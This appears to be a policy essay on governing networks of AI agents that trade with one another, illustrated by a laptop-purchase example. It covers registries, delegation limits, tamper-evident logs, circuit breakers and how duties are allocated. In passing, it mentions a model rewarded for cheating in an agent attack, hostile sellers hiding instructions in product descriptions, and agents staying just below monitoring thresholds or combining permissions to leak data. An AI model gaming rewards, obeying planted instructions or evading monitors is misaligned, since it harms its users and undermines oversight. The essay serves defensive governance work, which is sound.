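The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo *When AI Agents Meet* is an agenda rather than a draft law. It announces a follow-up seminar on who is best placed to carry out each action.

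Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a more detailed proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*. It starts from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills instead of a single model. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third run the calculations. Together they could produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. If such a network grew without anyone planning it, people might not notice when it became dangerous.

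One proposal would have agents trade inside controlled digital markets with four layers of defence. The first is the market's own rules, including identities, fees and automatic pauses. The second is a set of minimum safety standards that each agent must meet before it enters. In the third, people and software monitor the market as a whole, and in the fourth, outside institutions add liability, insurance and international standards. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and points out that it can't be fully sealed and still be useful, because a purchasing agent, for example, must be able to buy real laptops.

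Several layers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues say this too, but they also suggest using AI to judge finished work, decide penalties and attack defences to test them. If all of these AIs ran on one model, they could share a blind spot, like the bank's five fraud detectors. The hypothesis about AGI is also speculative, but most of the tools don't depend on it and would be just as useful against a problem like an outdated laptop price.

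Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough, because safety will depend on the world that agents share once they collaborate. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* goes further and calls the individual model the wrong unit of analysis. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first claim better than the second. The agents organised themselves through a software store that OpenAI could have changed without retraining any model. But training had also rewarded the main model for cheating, and no change to the store would have corrected that.

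### Identifiers and registries

Before the purchasing agent hires a search agent from a directory, it needs to know that some real firm answers for it. An identifier could provide this in four steps:

1. The search firm proves its legal identity to a registry.
2. The registry lists an identifier for the agent along with a public cryptographic key. The agent keeps the matching private key secret.
3. The purchasing agent sends a random number. The search agent signs it with the private key, and the purchasing agent checks the signature against the public key.
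4. The registry confirms that the firm still stands behind the agent and shows any certificates, such as a list of the tools the agent can use.

A marketplace could run the registry for its own members, or an independent body could run one for many marketplaces. The purchasing agent doesn't have to learn the firm's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to be linked to a verified owner before they can enter, including agents created by other agents.

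Existing tools do part of this job. Many online services give each user's software an access token, but a token works for only one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several. Internet addresses change, and many users can share one.

Copying makes it harder to track an agent's reputation. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another over time. Thin identity is enough for the company to find out whom to sue. A reputation system needs thick identity, because otherwise a seller could delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical copy with a clean one.

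Identity checks would not catch an honest mistake such as the old price. Certificates are supposed to help with quality, but their reliability depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

### Passing on only part of a permission

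Under a rule of limited delegation, an agent can pass on only permissions that it has and that the task requires. The purchasing agent, which has authority to spend $50,000, might let the search agent read the laptop specification, query sellers and spend $20 on price data, with all these permissions expiring after two hours. If the search agent delegates work to another agent, it can pass on no more than these permissions.

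The rule has to divide budgets as well as cap them. If the purchasing agent could give three helpers a limit of $50,000 each, none would exceed its parent's limit, but together they could spend $150,000. So the amounts an agent passes on, plus what it spends itself, must stay within its own limit. The seller's system also has to check the limit at the time of sale, which would have stopped the agent that bought servers under an expired authorisation.

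The company would set the original permissions, and the marketplace would enforce them between firms. Tsipursky's *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts* proposes a plain-language "permission receipt" for the company's side. It would state what an agent may read, change and spend, whom it may contact, when its credentials expire, and which actions need a named person's approval. Some of the software exists. According to El Financiero's *Los agentes inteligentes que pueden ayudarnos a ponernos de acuerdo* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a secure environment and keeps its credentials there.

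Even when each agent has narrow permissions, two agents can combine them. For example, an agent that can read customer records could pass them to one that can send email. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market into compartments to guard against a sudden rise in the agents' collective capability, and the same barriers could help here. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call an agent with access to data. The gateway would delay every legitimate request, and it would still have to detect harmful ones.

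### Shared logs

If the company suspects that it overpaid, it needs the records of all three firms. Tomašev and colleagues propose a shared log that participants can only add to. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the previous entry. Changing even one character of an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so everyone can see that someone has altered the record.

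In the laptop case, the log would show where the old price came from, but a person would still have to decide which agent should have checked, and therefore who should bear the $8,000.

Each firm could keep its negotiations private by storing its own messages and putting only their fingerprints in the shared log. In a dispute, the firms would hand over their messages and the investigator would check them against the fingerprints. Each message should include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could work out a price by trying every likely figure until the fingerprint matched. The marketplace must also require firms to keep messages for a fixed period, because the investigator can't recover a deleted message from its fingerprint.

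This kind of log shows whether an entry was later altered, but not whether it was false when made, and it misses anything that agents exchange elsewhere. The marketplace is the obvious choice to run the log, but it shouldn't hold the only copy because it might itself be at fault. Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* proposes a simpler record of who deployed which agents, so that courts can settle liability. That would be quicker to build than the US stock markets' Consolidated Audit Trail, but it would identify the three firms without showing where the old price came in.

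### Tests among friends, rivals and attackers

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends testing several interacting agents in a closed environment, rather than only testing one agent's responses. For the purchasing agent, a tester could build a simulated market and vary the other agents in it. Cooperative sellers would answer truthfully, competing sellers would bargain hard and watch each other's prices, and hostile sellers would hide instructions in their product descriptions. The tester would record how much the agent overpaid, whether it revealed its limit and whether it ever exceeded its authority, then repeat the runs with more sellers and different models.

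An agent that does well with one group may do badly with another. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together. The article raises the possibility that when such agents meet strangers on the open internet, those strangers might trick them into working against their users. A purchasing agent that has learned to trust its teammates' figures could be especially likely to accept the old laptop price.

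Nobody can test every mixture of models, so testers have to choose. With four sellers and models from four vendors, there are 35 possible combinations, of which Lee's pricing experiments covered 11. With ten vendors there are 715, and testing each 20 times would take 14,300 runs. Digi24's *Pe internet crește ceva nou. Cine răspunde pentru agenții AI?*, a Romanian commentary, proposes concentrating tests on high-impact uses, above all where systems share data sources, suppliers or objectives. That priority is sensible because such sharing makes agents fail together.

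Developers can run these tests before release, but the marketplace's operator knows which agents are present. The operator could keep a private test area where members' agents interact before they trade, so that no seller has to give its software to a rival. The results would still go out of date whenever a member updated its agent.

### Pauses and reversals

Suppose thousands of purchasing agents use the same outdated price list and start ordering at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers", similar to trading pauses, that respond in stages. When orders rise unusually fast, the marketplace first slows the agents responsible or charges them more for each action. If that fails, it stops all but essential activity. It then examines the cause and resumes trading once it has contained the problem.

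Small charges alone could discourage some misuse. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 200-message negotiation would cost 20 cents, but a million attempts to find a weakness in a seller's agent would cost $1,000.

Pauses are hard to calibrate. If the marketplace checks for trouble once a minute and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will stop trading without cause more than once a day on average. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but agents may learn to stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to be secret and changeable, as in a financial audit. This secrecy would make it hard for a seller whose agent is suspended to find out why or contest the decision.

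A pause also requires a way to separate agents from people. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own connections to a website, called "agent channels", which the operator can close during an incident while human customers continue to shop.

When a pause comes too late, a rollback can reverse what an agent has done. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments. Two firms could agree that their sale becomes void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. But a laptop that has left the warehouse is harder to recall than a payment, and easy reversals could make companies supervise their agents less carefully. To limit that carelessness, Chan and colleagues would make users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

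### Joint investigation

The search agent's developer can't see how the agent's outdated price affected the buyer. Chan and colleagues therefore want counterparties, including other agents, to be able to report incidents. Such reports would also cover agents that people run on their own computers, which no vendor monitors. But agents could produce convincing false reports in large numbers, so the body receiving the reports would need to verify who sent them.

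An investigator would then order the firms to preserve their records and combine the three sides of the negotiation into one timeline. Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that include the agents' instructions, tool use and the state of their environment, because messages alone may not explain a decision. Software could turn the logs into a diagram of how the failure spread, but earlier tests with language models suggest that a person should check the software's conclusions.

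No one would open an investigation over $8,000. If the same search agent had misled 5,000 buyers by $8,000 each, the total would be $40 million, and only a body that received reports from many buyers would notice. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues found that civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed governments or companies to respond. California and the EU now require some developers to report, but neither has set up a standing body to investigate across several firms.

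### Who should have the duties?

Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI, doubts that monitoring and enforcement by principals will be enough when agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. If he is right, a law that puts every duty on the company that deploys an agent will require supervision that the company can't provide. A better principle is to give each duty to whoever can observe the problem and act on it.

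| Party | Duties that fit | Why it can't do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test models with copies and strangers; help trace misuse | They don't choose the agent's permissions or counterparties |
| Deployers | Set permissions and budgets; register agents; keep their own messages | They see one side of each exchange |
| Platforms | Admit agents; run the shared log; pause trading | They profit from busy agents and control only their own market |
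| Protocol bodies | Define common formats for identity, delegation and logs | They can't punish anyone |
| States | Compel disclosure; investigate; supervise registries and platforms | They act slowly and within their borders |

In the laptop purchase, the marketplace would have the central role. It could require a date on every listed price and refuse prices older than a week. This would have prevented the loss and cost less than any investigation. There is also reason to supervise the marketplace, because it earns a fee on each sale whether or not the price is fair.

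If the agents had met on the open web, there would be no marketplace to write that rule. Protocol bodies could add a date field to the standard format for offers, but sellers could leave it empty. Reid and colleagues point out that a company has few controls of its own in an open environment. States would therefore matter more, even though they are the slowest party in the table.

### Privacy and the cost to small firms

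Identifiers could help a company, a government or a thief follow what people do through their agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reduced anonymity can endanger personal safety and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that not every use of an agent should require a link to an identity. A marketplace could ask for such a link before a $48,000 purchase but not before a search for laptop reviews. Having an intermediary hold the names protects people from their counterparties but also creates a single store of names that attackers would want to steal.

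*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to an account without universal registration. An investigator places a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the suspicious agent will read it. The agent's vendor then searches its records for that text to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries gave almost perfect detection when nobody tried to avoid them. A second kind relies on meaning instead of exact words, so paraphrasing does not remove it. An adversary can still filter or corrupt the text, but then its agent does worse at its task. These are the researchers' own results. The method also shifts part of the privacy problem to vendors, who have to keep records of what their customers' agents read.

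Small firms complain instead that fixed costs add more to each of their sales. If certification costs $20,000 a year, it adds 2 cents to each sale for a seller with a million sales and $20 for a seller with a thousand. Bonds can also be harder on small firms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before important tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently. Suppose a seller can gain $3,000 by lying, keeps the gain even when caught, and the marketplace detects a third of lies. The bond must exceed $9,000 to make lying unprofitable on average, and an honest small seller may not have $9,000 to spare.

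They reply that disclosure duties should depend on a firm's scale. The marketplace could also set duties by the size of the transaction, so that a small firm selling one laptop faces fewer than a large firm selling ten thousand. But exemptions work less well when agents are easy to copy, because a large seller could divide its business among many small accounts. Having no rules can also harm careful small firms. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and buyers can't see that it is safer, they will choose one without the checks.

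### Power over the registry

The operator of a registry that everyone needs can decide who does business. It could delay a rival's application, charge the rival higher fees or share information with a favoured company. Software vendors already use control over access in this way. El Financiero reports that some admit only their own agents, while others admit outside agents but charge for each operation. A protocol can also favour its designers. Chan and colleagues warn that companies that depend on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes adverts hard for agents to block.

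Tomašev and colleagues accept that central enforcement risks capture by powerful people, or even by the agents it is supposed to control, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. One remedy is several registries with a common format, so that an agent rejected by one can apply to another. But registries may compete for customers by checking less, which was the problem with TRUSTe. Licensing the registries, auditing a sample of their decisions and giving applicants a right of appeal would reduce both dangers. Preventing a marketplace from owning the only registry its competitors can use would also help.

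### Agents that don't identify themselves

Identifiers can hinder fraudsters who don't register their agents truthfully, because other parties can treat unidentified agents differently. This is a reply to the criticism that identifiers burden only honest firms. A marketplace could limit an unidentified agent to browsing or to sales below $100, much as web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection. It could also offer identified agents faster service to encourage identification. An attacker would then have to steal an identity or accept very limited access.

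This works less well when an agent can pass for a person. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from software are unreliable, and a shop that blocked every visitor it couldn't identify would lose human customers. It also fails when an agent has no owner, because thin identity then can't link the agent to a principal. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts "self-sovereign" agents that copy themselves between computers and pay their own bills. OpenAI's agents did not do this in July, when their model stayed on the company's own machines. If such agents appear, control will depend on the companies that sell them computing power or accept their payments.

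### Is it too early to legislate?

Established firms had few deliberately connected agents in mid-2026, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. A law that fixed a format for identifiers now could lock in a poor design for years. But *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that guardrails must be in place in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz want Europe to build the infrastructure first and let others follow.

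The tools don't all need to be introduced together. Chan and colleagues note that human oversight of an agent and rollbacks are useful even if only one company adopts them, while identifiers and communication protocols need wide adoption. They don't rank the tools but write that encouraging the use of agent channels could be time-sensitive, because agents may soon be able to operate ordinary websites well.

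Legislators could therefore start with powers that don't depend on a particular technology. They could require firms to preserve records after a serious incident and authorise one body to collect them from every firm involved. Governments could test the other rules through their own purchasing. A ministry that needs laptops could admit only sellers whose agents carry identifiers and keep messages for a year. It could then publish what this cost and how many disputes were resolved using the logs, and change the terms in the next contract. Governments would learn little from such a pilot about hostile agents on the open web, since sellers who want government business have good reason to behave.
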